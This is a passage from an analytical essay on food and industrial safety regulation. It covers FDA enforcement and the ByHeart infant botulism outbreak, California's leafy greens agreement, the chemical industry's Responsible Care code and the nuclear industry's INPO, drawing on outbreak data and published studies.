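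Park's fine was $250, but a first offence of this kind can bring up to a year in prison. Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran the Iowa egg company behind a large Salmonella outbreak in 2010, pleaded guilty under the same doctrine, and each was sentenced to three months in prison. Critics object that it is unjust to imprison people for a violation they did not know about. The argument for the doctrine is that it encourages managers to ask for test results, which they would have a reason to avoid if the law punished only knowing shipment.

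The 2011 Act also gave FDA the power to order a recall, which it had lacked in the PCA case. FDA must first give the firm a chance to act voluntarily, and most firms do. It issued its first order only in 2018, to a company selling Salmonella-contaminated products made from the plant kratom.

### Whether people got sick less often

The best evidence on the 1996 meat rule comes from FoodNet, a system in which CDC and health departments count laboratory-confirmed infections in ten US areas. FSIS phased in the rule's hazard analysis requirement between 1998 and 2000, starting with the largest plants. By 2010 the rate of E. coli O157 infections was 44% lower than in 1996–98. The rate of Salmonella infections had not fallen, although the rule also set standards for Salmonella.

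The fall in E. coli is encouraging because beef is a major source of that strain, but other things changed too. In 1994 FSIS had declared ground beef containing the strain illegal to sell, and restaurant chains had begun to demand tests from their suppliers. The rule applied to every plant, so there were no exempt plants to compare with. The failure on Salmonella also has more than one explanation. Much Salmonella reaches people through foods that FSIS does not regulate. A federal appeals court also weakened the rule in 2001, holding that the department could not shut down Supreme Beef, a Texas grinder, merely because its meat had failed the Salmonella standard.

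There is less evidence about the 2011 Act. GAO found that FDA had completed 41 of the 46 requirements it examined, but had no process for assessing whether the nine rules prevented illness. FDA had mostly tracked whether firms complied with three of them. Officials said they had prioritized writing the rules over measuring their results.

### ByHeart and a hazard no one was looking for

In November 2025 ByHeart, which made about 1% of the infant formula sold in the United States, recalled all its products after babies who had drunk its formula developed botulism. The bacterium Clostridium botulinum forms spores that are generally harmless to adults but can grow in an infant's gut and release a toxin that causes paralysis. FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025) gives a final count of 48 cases in 17 states. All the babies were hospitalized and none died. It was the first documented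 US botulism outbreak from infant formula.

Most of the legal process had worked as designed. FDA had inspected both of ByHeart's operating plants in February and March 2025. It cited lapses in manufacturing practice at one and asked for corrections, and required no action at the other. After the outbreak, inspectors returned and found the bacterium in a milk powder ByHeart used as an ingredient, but found nothing else in the plants that could explain the illnesses. More frequent inspections might not have prevented the illnesses.

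The contamination was sometimes common enough to detect. ByHeart tested 36 samples of finished formula, and six were positive, all from two batches that sick babies had drunk. If a sixth of the cans in a batch are contaminated, ten random samples have about an 84% chance of including at least one of them. Investigators had chosen batches they already suspected, so other batches may have been much cleaner. But a modest testing programme could probably have caught these two if it had looked for botulism. Such tests need specialised laboratories and can take more than two weeks. FDA has since asked the international commission that advises on food microbiology to reconsider its published view on whether the tests are useful for formula.

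Disease surveillance was slow to detect the outbreak but moved quickly once it did. CDC's *When People Got Sick* (2025) dates the first illness to 24 December 2023, more than 22 months before the recall. CDC (2025) connected 10 earlier cases to the formula only by going back over old reports. Infant botulism is rare and has many possible sources, so an isolated case looks like bad luck. ByHeart's small market share revealed the pattern. Between August and 10 November 2025, 84 babies across the country received treatment for botulism, and 36 of them had drunk powdered formula. With a 1% share, ByHeart should have accounted for fewer than one of the 36, but it accounted for 15. According to FDA's *Clostridium botulinum/Infant Formula/Nov 2025*, officials recommended a recall on the day CDC told FDA about the cluster, and ByHeart recalled two lots the next day and everything else three days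 later. Even so, inspectors kept finding the formula in shops, and in December FDA sent warning letters to four large retailers.

The outbreak also reached a second brand, Nara Organics, whose formula also had under 1% of the market. Nara recalled its formula in June 2026 after babies fell ill, and there were four cases in the end. The formula was made in Europe, but the milk came from Organic West Milk, which had also supplied ByHeart. FDA had asked Organic West Milk for a list of its customers during the earlier investigation, but the list left out the link to Nara, according to FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2026). A full list could have led FDA to Nara before babies became sick in April and May.

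The genomes of bacteria from a baby who had drunk Nara formula matched those of bacteria from a ByHeart patient and from four unopened ByHeart cans, and FDA concluded that the two outbreaks had a common source. By late October 2026, FDA's *Post-Outbreak Response Activities* still gave no root cause. FDA had tested 48 samples of milk powder from four suppliers, and none matched the outbreak, but so few samples could easily have missed rare contamination. If 1% of the powder from all four suppliers had been contaminated, the 48 samples would have missed it 62% of the time. If 1% of the powder from only one supplier had been contaminated, the 12 samples from that supplier would have missed it 89% of the time.

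FDA has not accused ByHeart of skimping on a known safety step, so ByHeart does not look like a careless firm exploiting careful rivals. It is closer to Jensen Farms, whose auditor followed a checklist that was weak on Listeria. Requiring every firm to control the hazards it has identified gives little protection from a hazard that the whole industry has overlooked. In a July letter, FDA (2026) reminded formula makers that they must evaluate the hazards in their ingredients and, where they rely on a supplier to control a hazard, verify that the supplier does so.

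### Too few inspectors

Congress set inspection targets but never gave FDA the staff to meet them. GAO found that the agency had missed its domestic targets every year since 2018, though only narrowly before the pandemic. FDA had 432 investigators in July 2024, and nearly a quarter of them were already eligible to retire. Nearly a third of the domestic inspections it counted were attempts that it did not complete, often because the plant had closed down or was not running that day. An inspection costs FDA an average of $28,600 at a high-risk facility and $14,900 at any other, so inspecting all 75,000 facilities on schedule would cost about $335 million a year.

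The target for foreign inspections was never realistic. The Act required 19,200 a year from 2016, but FDA has never done more than 1,727. In 2023 its own analysts concluded that the right number was 4,695, but GAO found that the agency had neither told Congress nor used the figure in its planning. Inspections have since fallen further. NDTV's *Cyclospora Outbreak Follows Years Of Declining Foreign Food Inspections* reports 1,140 in the 2025 fiscal year, down 17%, while CBS News counted just under 1,000 for 2025, down 29%. Both counts are around 5 or 6% of the target.

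The Trump administration cut 3,500 jobs, sparing inspectors but eliminating more than half of the staff who booked their travel. In *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*, Waldman and Roberts (2025) report that about two dozen current and former FDA officials blamed the staffing cuts for the decline in inspections. A spokeswoman for FDA's parent department answered that relying on a single statistic ignores a system that puts its people where the risk is greatest.

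In the summer of 2026, Cyclospora, a parasite that causes long bouts of diarrhoea, infected 12,883 people in 21 states, according to IBTimes UK's *FDA Completed Just 5% of Foreign Food Inspection Target* (2026), which cites the *Washington Post*. FDA blamed lettuce from Taylor Farms de Mexico, which it had not inspected for seven years. The lack of inspections may not have caused the outbreak, since the last one, in 2019, found no violations, and Mexican authorities say they have found no contamination there. FDA's slow response may have mattered more, as its inspectors did not reach the site until mid-August, about a month after the recall.

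The FDA is handing more of its routine inspections to the states and keeping foreign and high-risk ones for itself, according to National Law Review's *FDA Continues Shift of Inspections to States and Development of AI Tools* (2026). States already do about half of the inspections at food-processing plants. Agri-Pulse reported that they have received about $34 million a year in federal money for food safety work, and that FDA officials had warned them to expect less.

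### The burden on small firms

A food safety plan can take a much larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large firm's. If a plan costs $20,000 a year to write, follow and document, that is 4% of revenue for a business with $500,000 in sales, but only 0.08% for one the size of PCA. Before the Act passed, small producers argued that rules designed for large factories would drive them out of business and do little for safety, since a small producer can make only a few people ill.

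Congress largely accepted this. Businesses with less than about $1 million in yearly food sales do not need a full plan and can instead declare to FDA that they control their hazards or comply with state and local food law. They remain liable for selling contaminated food, and FDA can withdraw the exemption after an outbreak. PCA would have been far above the limit.

Consumer groups replied that a weakest-link harm can start at a firm of any size. The exemption seems sensible for a bakery that supplies one town, because it can harm only its own customers. But a firm's sales are a poor guide to danger when its product is an ingredient, as PCA's peanut paste was. In 2023 health officials found raised lead levels in 566 children who had eaten apple purée and applesauce flavoured with cinnamon, across 44 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico.

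Small meat plants cannot legally operate without an inspector. In *FSIS Staffing Losses Put Small Meat Processing at Risk*, written for a coalition that campaigns for small and sustainable farms, Zaks (2026) reported that FSIS lost 786 inspection and veterinary staff between January 2025 and June 2026. She wanted the government to rebuild the federal workforce and expand state inspection, partly because the shortage threatened the plants' survival.

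## California leafy greens: a voluntary agreement almost every firm joined

Since 2007, the companies that sell California's lettuce, spinach and other leafy greens have paid state inspectors to audit the farms that supply them. No law requires this, but the scheme covers about 99% of the greens the state produces. Few voluntary schemes have come so close to full participation, so this one helps show which dangers remain when almost every firm joins.

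### One field of spinach

On 14 September 2006, FDA told Americans not to eat bagged spinach because E. coli O157:H7 was making people ill in several states. The next day it widened the warning to all fresh spinach. Calvin (2007), in *Outbreak Linked to Spinach Forces Reassessment of Food Safety Practices*, wrote that FDA had never made such a sweeping announcement about an American fruit or vegetable. Shops sold no fresh spinach for five days, and spinach from California's main growing area stayed off the market for another ten days. The outbreak made 204 people ill across 26 states and Canada. Of these, 104 went to hospital, 31 developed a form of kidney failure and three died.

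Investigators traced the outbreak to a single 1,002-pound load of spinach from a 2.8-acre field. Americans had eaten 680 million pounds of fresh spinach the year before. River water, cattle faeces and wild pig faeces from the same ranch contained the outbreak strain, but the nearest of these samples was almost a mile from the field, and nobody worked out how the bacteria reached the crop. FDA had published voluntary safety guidelines for farms in 1998, but the grower had not hired an outside auditor to check the farm against them before that season.

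Other growers lost sales too. Over the six months to late February 2007, retail sales of bagged spinach were 43% lower than a year earlier, and sales of bagged salads without spinach were 8% lower. Two smaller outbreaks involving lettuce probably contributed to the drop in salad sales.

### How the agreement works

California law allows firms that trade in a crop to write a marketing agreement, a contract that the state's agriculture department supervises and that binds only those who sign it. The Leafy Greens Marketing Agreement began in early 2007. Its members are handlers, the firms that ship greens from farms to shops, restaurants and salad factories. Members must refuse greens from any farm that does not follow the agreement's safety rules, and must be able to trace what they sell. The agreement does not cover growers who sell directly to the public at farmers' markets and roadside stands.

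The agreement's rules were much more specific than FDA's 1998 guidelines, which said only that water should be adequate for its intended use. Farms had to test well water every month for generic E. coli, mostly harmless bacteria that indicate faecal contamination, and act if the count passed a set limit.

According to *Food Safety Practices and Costs Under the California Leafy Greens Marketing Agreement* (Calvin, Jensen and colleagues, 2017), state employees audit each handler at least every six to eight weeks during harvest, and on each scheduled visit they also check one of the farms that supply it. They announce most visits, but at least one a season is a surprise. Handlers pay for the audits through a levy on the volume they ship, which was 1.5 cents a carton in 2012. The industry thus pays for its own audits, as PCA did, but no handler can pick its auditor or switch to a more lenient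 one.

The California Department of Food and Agriculture's *California Leafy Green Products Handler Marketing Agreement* sets the penalties. A handler that knowingly sells greens produced in breach of the rules, or repeats an earlier violation, loses its certification for at least two weeks. A further serious violation brings an indefinite suspension, and one after that usually brings at least two years without certification. Handlers may leave the agreement at the end of any fiscal year, but not while they are in violation.

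Losing certification hurts a company mainly because it can lose customers. According to Food Safety Magazine, shops and restaurants supported the scheme by buying California greens only from companies that had passed the state's audits.

### Why almost everyone joined

By 1 April 2007, 71 handlers with more than 99% of California's leafy greens volume had signed the agreement. All three of Olson's exceptions (a small group, separate rewards and compulsion) were at least partly present.

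The group was small because the agreement bound handlers instead of farms. California had 1,486 farms growing lettuce in 2012, while the agreement had only about 100 handlers. The four largest shippers of iceberg lettuce controlled an estimated 60% of the volume from California and Arizona. Calvin and colleagues explain that this design was partly makeshift, because the state had few legal tools for regulating farm practices and the industry wanted a programme in place before the next season.

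Large retail and restaurant buyers were demanding better safety, and membership also gave firms access to Canada, the biggest export market, which announced on 4 May 2007 that it would accept California greens only from members. Participation rose afterwards, and Science News' *Lettuce Liability* counted about 118 signatories. But firms with over 99% of the volume had signed a month before the announcement, so Canada's rule can explain why some smaller firms joined but not why coverage was so high.

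Government regulation was a real possibility. FDA had told the industry to take the lead but had left open the option of mandatory rules, California legislators were calling for tougher standards, and Congress had scheduled hearings. Part of the industry even wanted a law. Progressive Grocer's *Calif. Leafy Green Marketing Pact 'Opening Salvo' in Foodborne Illness Fight* reported that the United Fresh Produce Association, a trade group, thought the agreement helpful but no substitute for federal standards on all produce, including imports.

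These pressures arrived within a few months of one another, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. The low cost of joining must have helped. Food Safety News' *California Leafy Greens growers spend less than $60 per acre* (2026) puts large members' average spending on food safety at $54.63 an acre, up from $24.04 twenty years ago. An acre usually yields 25,000 to 40,000 heads, so the spending comes to about a fifth of a cent per head. If safety cost a tenth of revenue, an industry might struggle to sign up 99% of its firms, even after a disaster.

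California's figure also overstates the share of US leafy greens that the rules covered. Arizona, which supplies most winter greens, set up a similar agreement in October 2007, but it covered only about 75% of the state's volume, according to the Federal Register (2009). *Risk assessment of Escherichia coli O157:H7 along the farm-to-fork fresh-cut romaine lettuce* gives a later figure of 90% of US leafy greens for the two agreements combined.

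### The outbreaks continued

The agreement changed what farms do. Calvin and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of firms tested their water monthly in 2006, averaging 11 tests a month. In 2007 all of them did, averaging 52. Two surveys found that spending on food safety more than doubled that year.

It is much less clear whether fewer people fell ill. FDA and CDC identified 28 outbreaks between 2009 and 2017 in which leafy greens were the confirmed or suspected source of E. coli that produce Shiga toxin, the group that includes O157:H7. That is more than three a year, while Calvin counted 24 leafy greens outbreaks of all kinds from 1996 to about 2006. The two counts aren't comparable, because the later one includes suspected links, Americans were eating more romaine, and laboratories had become better at connecting scattered cases. Both also include greens grown outside California. Calvin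 and colleagues and the surveys they cite measured practices and costs, not illness.

The worst of the later outbreaks came in the spring of 2018, when romaine lettuce from around Yuma, on the border of Arizona and California, made 210 people ill and killed five. FDA's *Environmental Assessment of Factors Potentially Contributing to the Contamination of Romaine Lettuce* (2018) traced the suspect lettuce to 36 fields on 23 farms. Investigators found the outbreak strain only in a 3.5-mile stretch of an irrigation canal. Farmers had mixed canal water with pesticides and sprayed it over the crop, including after a February frost that probably damaged the leaves. Samples from a large cattle feedlot beside the canal tested negative, and FDA found no obvious route from the feedlot to the water. According to AGDAILY's *FDA clears feedlot of being source in Arizona E. coli outbreak*, FDA later worried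 that people had misread its findings about the feedlot.

That November FDA told Americans to avoid all romaine after a second outbreak, which made 62 people ill and killed nobody. According to FDA's *Investigation Summary* (2019), investigators found the strain in reservoir sediment on a farm in Santa Maria, California. The farm had a procedure for treating its water, but its records did not show enough sanitizer to make the water safe, and some treatment tanks contained undissolved cakes of sanitizer.

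Another romaine outbreak followed in 2019. Chen, Patel and colleagues found that a strain behind several of these outbreaks had emerged in late 2015 and kept coming back (*Reoccurring Escherichia coli O157:H7 Strain Linked to Leafy Greens–Associated Outbreaks, 2016–2019*, 2023).

### Outsiders, rule-breakers or weak rules

The owner of the Santa Maria farm, Adam Bros. Farms, did not belong to the agreement, which by then covered 98% of California's volume, according to Vegetable Growers News' *Leafy greens' group responds to FDA romaine lettuce findings* (2018). It still had buyers. Produce Business noted that its recalled lettuce and cauliflower had gone to wholesalers in the United States, Mexico and Canada, although the cauliflower, which the agreement does not cover, may account for the foreign sales. A commentary in Perishable News' *Leafy Greens Marketing Agreement Adopts New, More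 Stringent Food Safety Practices* asked who was still buying from the 1% outside the agreement and called keeping them out of commercial trade a financial and moral obligation.

But the farm may not have caused the whole outbreak. Some of the suspect lettuce came from other farms that did not use the reservoir, and FDA could not find a source of contamination on them. FDA also did not say whether the 23 farms in the Yuma outbreak belonged to either agreement. The contaminated lettuce must have come from more than one farm, and the agreements covered most of the region's volume, so at least one of those farms was probably a member.

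If so, it may have broken the rules, or it may have followed rules that were too weak. The published findings on Yuma do not point to violations, and there are good reasons to suspect the rules were too weak. Calvin had warned in 2007 that the science behind them was thin. The limit on bacteria in water came from a federal standard for recreational water, and generic E. coli is not a specific sign of the deadly strain. Monthly testing can also miss contamination. If contaminated water flows past a farm for three days in a month, a single test on a random day has about a 10% chance of falling on one of those days.

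The agreement's board seems to have shared some of these doubts. In autumn 2018, according to Vegetable Growers News, the board changed the rules in five areas that might have contributed to the Yuma outbreak, including the treatment of water for overhead irrigation. It later tightened the rules on surface water again. Taylor Farms, a large salad company, went further and refused greens from growers who did not treat overhead irrigation water on site.

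In many outbreaks nobody can tell which explanation is right, because the evidence is gone. Leafy greens keep for 12 to 16 days, while officials take about 22 days to identify an outbreak, according to *Lessons Learned from a Decade of Investigations of Shiga Toxin–Producing Escherichia coli*. More than half of the investigations it covers ended with leafy greens as a suspected rather than confirmed source.

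### Low coverage and weak standards

Low coverage and weak standards can both lead to outbreaks, but they need different remedies. Suppose firms outside the agreement sell 1% of the greens and contamination risk is proportional to the amount sold. The table shows how much contamination would fall under each remedy.

| Risk per pound of outsiders' greens, compared with members' | Share of contamination from outsiders | Reduction if outsiders become as safe as members | Reduction if members halve their own risk |
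|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9% | 8% | 45% |
| 50 times | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| 100 times | 50% | 50% | 25% |

At 99% coverage, outsiders would have to be about 50 times as dangerous as members for bringing them in to reduce risk as much as halving the members' risk would. The careless firms in the earlier 20-firm example were that dangerous too, but they made up a tenth of the industry, so they accounted for most of the risk. Here, most of the remaining risk probably comes from members that follow the scheme's rules.

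Those firms also set the rules. Industry scientists draft them, government agencies and an independent scientific panel review them, and a board of 13 handlers decides whether to accept them. The state may add one member of the public to the board. California LGMA's *Committees* shows that produce companies also supply most members of the agreement's technical committee. Board members lose sales in an outbreak but don't bear the cost of a customer's kidney failure, so they will probably stop tightening the rules once another precaution would cost them more than the sales it would protect.

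A more charitable explanation for the weak rules is that nobody knew how the bacteria reached the fields. Raw lettuce goes through no step, such as roasting, that kills them, and government scientists had no better water limit to offer in 2007. The board also revised its rules within months of the Yuma outbreak, much faster than FDA did.

FDA's 2015 rule on produce set numerical limits on generic E. coli in the water growers use on crops before harvest. The agency postponed those limits after farmers objected, and in May 2024 it replaced them with a requirement that farms assess the risks to their water every year, considering the water's source, how they apply it and what happens on nearby land. If the danger comes from animals or manure on neighbouring land, farms must act within the same growing season. The largest farms had until April 2025 to comply.

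The 2015 rule binds most commercial growers, including farms like the one in Santa Maria, so it reduces the problem of growers staying outside the agreement. However, Calvin and colleagues found the rule generally less demanding than the agreement. It only recommends the written safety plan that the agreement requires, and it does not say how much of a crop to leave unharvested around signs of animals. Congress also barred the FDA from requiring outside audits under the rule, so a grower that stays out of the agreement can avoid audits unless its buyers insist on them.

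## Responsible Care: the chemical industry's voluntary code

California's produce companies can lose their certification, and usually some of their buyers, if they break their industry's own rules. The American chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, covered far more of what its members did, but for years a company that neglected it risked little more than embarrassment in front of its peers. Researchers can check how members behaved because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government every year.

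### Why the industry wrote a code

In 1984 a chemical release from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that other chemical companies' shares lost value too. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from the rest. A company that spent heavily on safety would therefore get little credit for it.

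The main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), responded in October 1989 by making Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its members, about 180 companies in the late 1990s, made most of the industry's output. They promised to follow ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 practices covering pollution, accidents, workers' health, transport, customers and neighbours. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

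The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required an ongoing reduction in waste without specifying how large. King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each member graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result.

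### A code without penalties

The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had not expelled anyone. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had reasons to be gentle, because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another and a trade association depends on its members' dues.

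Pressure on members increased slowly. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first only a consultant knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice, and began giving a committee the names of the companies furthest behind. Board members and staff then urged those companies to do more, and some companies reportedly resigned. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the rankings among them.

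Chemical distributors, which buy from the manufacturers and sell to users, were stricter with one another. In 1998 their association voted to require on-site inspections of members by an outside firm, and it later expelled nine companies that refused. Distributors had a commercial reason to accept this. Responsible Care required manufacturers to audit them, and one shared audit was less trouble than a separate audit by each manufacturer with its own checklist.

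The manufacturers were tougher on their distributors than on themselves. Researchers interviewed 16 mid-sized manufacturers in 1995, and some said the code had changed little inside their plants. But all 16 had started auditing the carriers that moved their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. Nash suggested that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners, which is roughly what supermarkets and restaurants did for California's lettuce.

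### Whether members cleaned up faster

King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using emissions reports from 3,606 plants that belonged to about 1,500 firms. There were 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because they were large firms, they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox adjusted emissions for plant size and sector, since bigger plants emit more and some products are dirtier to make. They first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the smallest spill that companies must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each narrow sector and year, they then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and predicted emissions,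 and a firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size.

Between 1990 and 1996, members' scores improved by 0.045 less per year than those of comparable non-members. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes, about 0.4, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between the firms that join and those that don't. The gap still favoured non-members but was no longer statistically significant. Only the few firms that joined or left after 1990 could provide evidence in this test.

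Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members did become cleaner. But the average non-member's yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while the average member's rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggested that the code might have helped most by drawing attention to the companies outside it. They also admitted that members may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were. In that case, members' slower improvement might only mean they had fewer easy cuts left.

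### Who joins a voluntary scheme

A scheme that outsiders trust but cannot check is useful to a company with something to hide. The company can join, point to its membership after an accident, and change nothing. Economists call this adverse selection: the scheme attracts the members it least wants because nobody can tell them apart from the others. A related problem is moral hazard, where a company becomes less careful after joining because membership protects it. Free riders can therefore be members as well as outsiders, so high membership does not show that few companies are free riding.

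Responsible Care does seem to have benefited its members. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body.

King and Lenox found that the association's members in 1990 were larger, better known and more concentrated on chemicals than other firms, and that they polluted more than other firms of their size and sector. This fits adverse selection, but most had probably joined the association before the code existed, so they cannot have joined to use it as cover for their pollution. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than the firms that stayed out, but so were the companies that left. King and Lenox saw no sign that dirty companies were rushing in or that clean ones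 were leaving to protect their reputations.

Lenox and Nash (2003) studied four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary, dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one programme, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

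Lenox presented the link with expulsion as speculation, and four programmes from such different industries cannot settle it. A strict programme may also end up with clean members because dirty firms stay away, and those firms can go on polluting. Expulsion reduces pollution only if it would take away something the firm needs, such as customers, and the firm would rather clean up than lose it.

### More pollution but fewer accidents

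In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (2013), the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried harder to separate the effect of the code from differences between the firms that join and those that don't. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this would offset roughly four years of that decline.

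They needed something that made a firm more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. For companies with several plants, they used features of the other plants. If officials in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a factory there, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to make some of the promised cuts anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant comes under the code although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Comparing many such plants with similar ones outside the programme should isolate the effect of the code. The comparison fails if Dow's engineers carry cleaner methods from New Jersey to Louisiana.

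The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, covered 2,735 plants. Members' pollution per employee was about 20% higher than non-members' in a simple comparison, but correcting for the kind of firm that joined shrank the gap to between 3% and 5%, which was not statistically different from zero. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so any cut in pollution from the code was probably small.

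After a BP well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a national commission recommended that the drilling industry copy Responsible Care. At the time nobody had tested whether the programme prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They concluded that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%.

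Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, count 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. In the raw figures, members of Responsible Care had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants each year, while non-members had 1.12. The estimated benefit of the code therefore depends on a model of how many accidents members would have had without it.

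| Type of accident | Predicted yearly accidents per 100 members' plants, without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Leaks, fires, explosions and breaches of safety rules related to the code | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

These predictions cannot all be right, because the accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first and so cannot be more frequent. The main results were significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than most researchers use, and the result for fatal accidents was not significant.

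Finger and Gamper-Rabindran got a more believable estimate with a simpler method. They matched members' plants with non-members' plants that looked similar in the data, and found that members had 0.66 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants. The members' actual rate was 1.59, so this is a reduction of about 30%. But matching can only account for differences recorded in the data. If the companies that joined already had more safety-minded managers, part of the reduction would be due to those managers rather than the code.

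If the code reduced accidents but not emissions, the most likely reason is that companies pay for their own accidents. An explosion destroys equipment and brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, so a chemical company, like Hirshleifer's islander, suffers from its own neglect. Preventing accidents can also be fairly cheap. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that much of it depends on senior managers' attention, which the code encouraged by making chief executives sign the yearly reports and face their peers at regular meetings. Workers also want a safe plant, so they have reason to cooperate.

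Cutting emissions often means redesigning a process or buying equipment to treat the waste. Many of the chemicals in the government's reports were not regulated, so a company might gain nothing by releasing less of them. Emissions are also easier to misreport than deaths, and some of the gap in pollution may come from members keeping better records.

### What outside certification changed

From 1994 members could ask for an outside review of their programmes, and about half had done so by July 2000. A consultant's team, which included managers from other chemical companies and someone from the local community, carried out the review. The team checked, for example, that a company had a plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who saw it.

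By October 2002 the association had replaced its codes with a single management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Li, Khanna and Vidovic date compulsory certification of members to 2005 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. King later wrote that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with directly helping the programme to "achieve its promise", in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*.

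The evidence that certification improved results is thin. Li and colleagues studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change at plants outside the programme. They found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Certification may also have had few accidents left to prevent if the code had already reduced them. It had more room to reduce emissions, which the code had failed to do without outside checks, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's pollution data end in 2001, too early to show whether certification helped.

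## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: self-regulation with a regulator behind it

Responsible Care required little of chemical companies that fell behind. In December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities founded a much stricter program, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to inspect and grade their plants. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, although no law requires it, and INPO is probably the strongest case for self-regulation in any dangerous industry. But it has always worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The NRC was already inspecting plants before the accident, and it can close any plant it considers unsafe.

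### Inspections, grades and an audience

INPO's teams visit each plant about every two years, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026), which the NRC and INPO wrote together. A full review has traditionally involved 18 to 25 specialists, some on loan from other utilities. They watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies, follow maintenance work and judge how well managers lead. They compare the plant with INPO's own standards, which go beyond the law. They grade it from 1 (the best) to 5 and tell the utility's chief executive the result in person.

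INPO shares the grades with other utilities but not with the public. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees described an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives how their plants had scored. An executive can dismiss a regulator's criticism as ignorant or political more easily than a poor grade shown to a room full of people who run reactors. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed this conference and the numerical grades among the reasons the system works.

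Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, but a review by senior executives ended by giving it more authority, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had dealt with specific safety problems.

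### Why a utility gives in

Rees took his title from the utilities' belief that one accident could ruin them all. Three Mile Island had given them good reason to believe it. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion article by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj.

Suppose a badly run plant has a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident, which would cost each of 30 other utilities $500 million in lost output and new rules. Each of the 30 has an expected loss of $5 million a year, and together they have an expected loss of $150 million. None of them would spend $20 million a year alone to fix the plant, but all would gain by splitting the bill, and INPO is a way to do that. In the 1980s most utilities also had a regional monopoly, so they did not lose customers by teaching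 another utility to run a safer plant.

Fear for a shared reputation can also make firms hide information. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. The two settled after other plant owners pressed them to.

Insurance adds a financial penalty. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, so when one utility wrecks its plant the others share the loss. NEIL sells only to INPO members and takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. American Nuclear Insurers, which is not a mutual, covers harm to the public and was already insuring the industry when Three Mile Island melted down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats this as a sign that mutuals are better at making firms careful.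 The comparison is imperfect, because the utilities founded NEIL just after that accident, when fear may also have made them more careful.

Sharing the cost of accidents did not by itself lead reactor owners to create a watchdog. In 1975 Congress changed the law so that they would have to help pay for a very large accident at any plant. But they would pay only after the accident, and they did not set up INPO until after an accident had happened.

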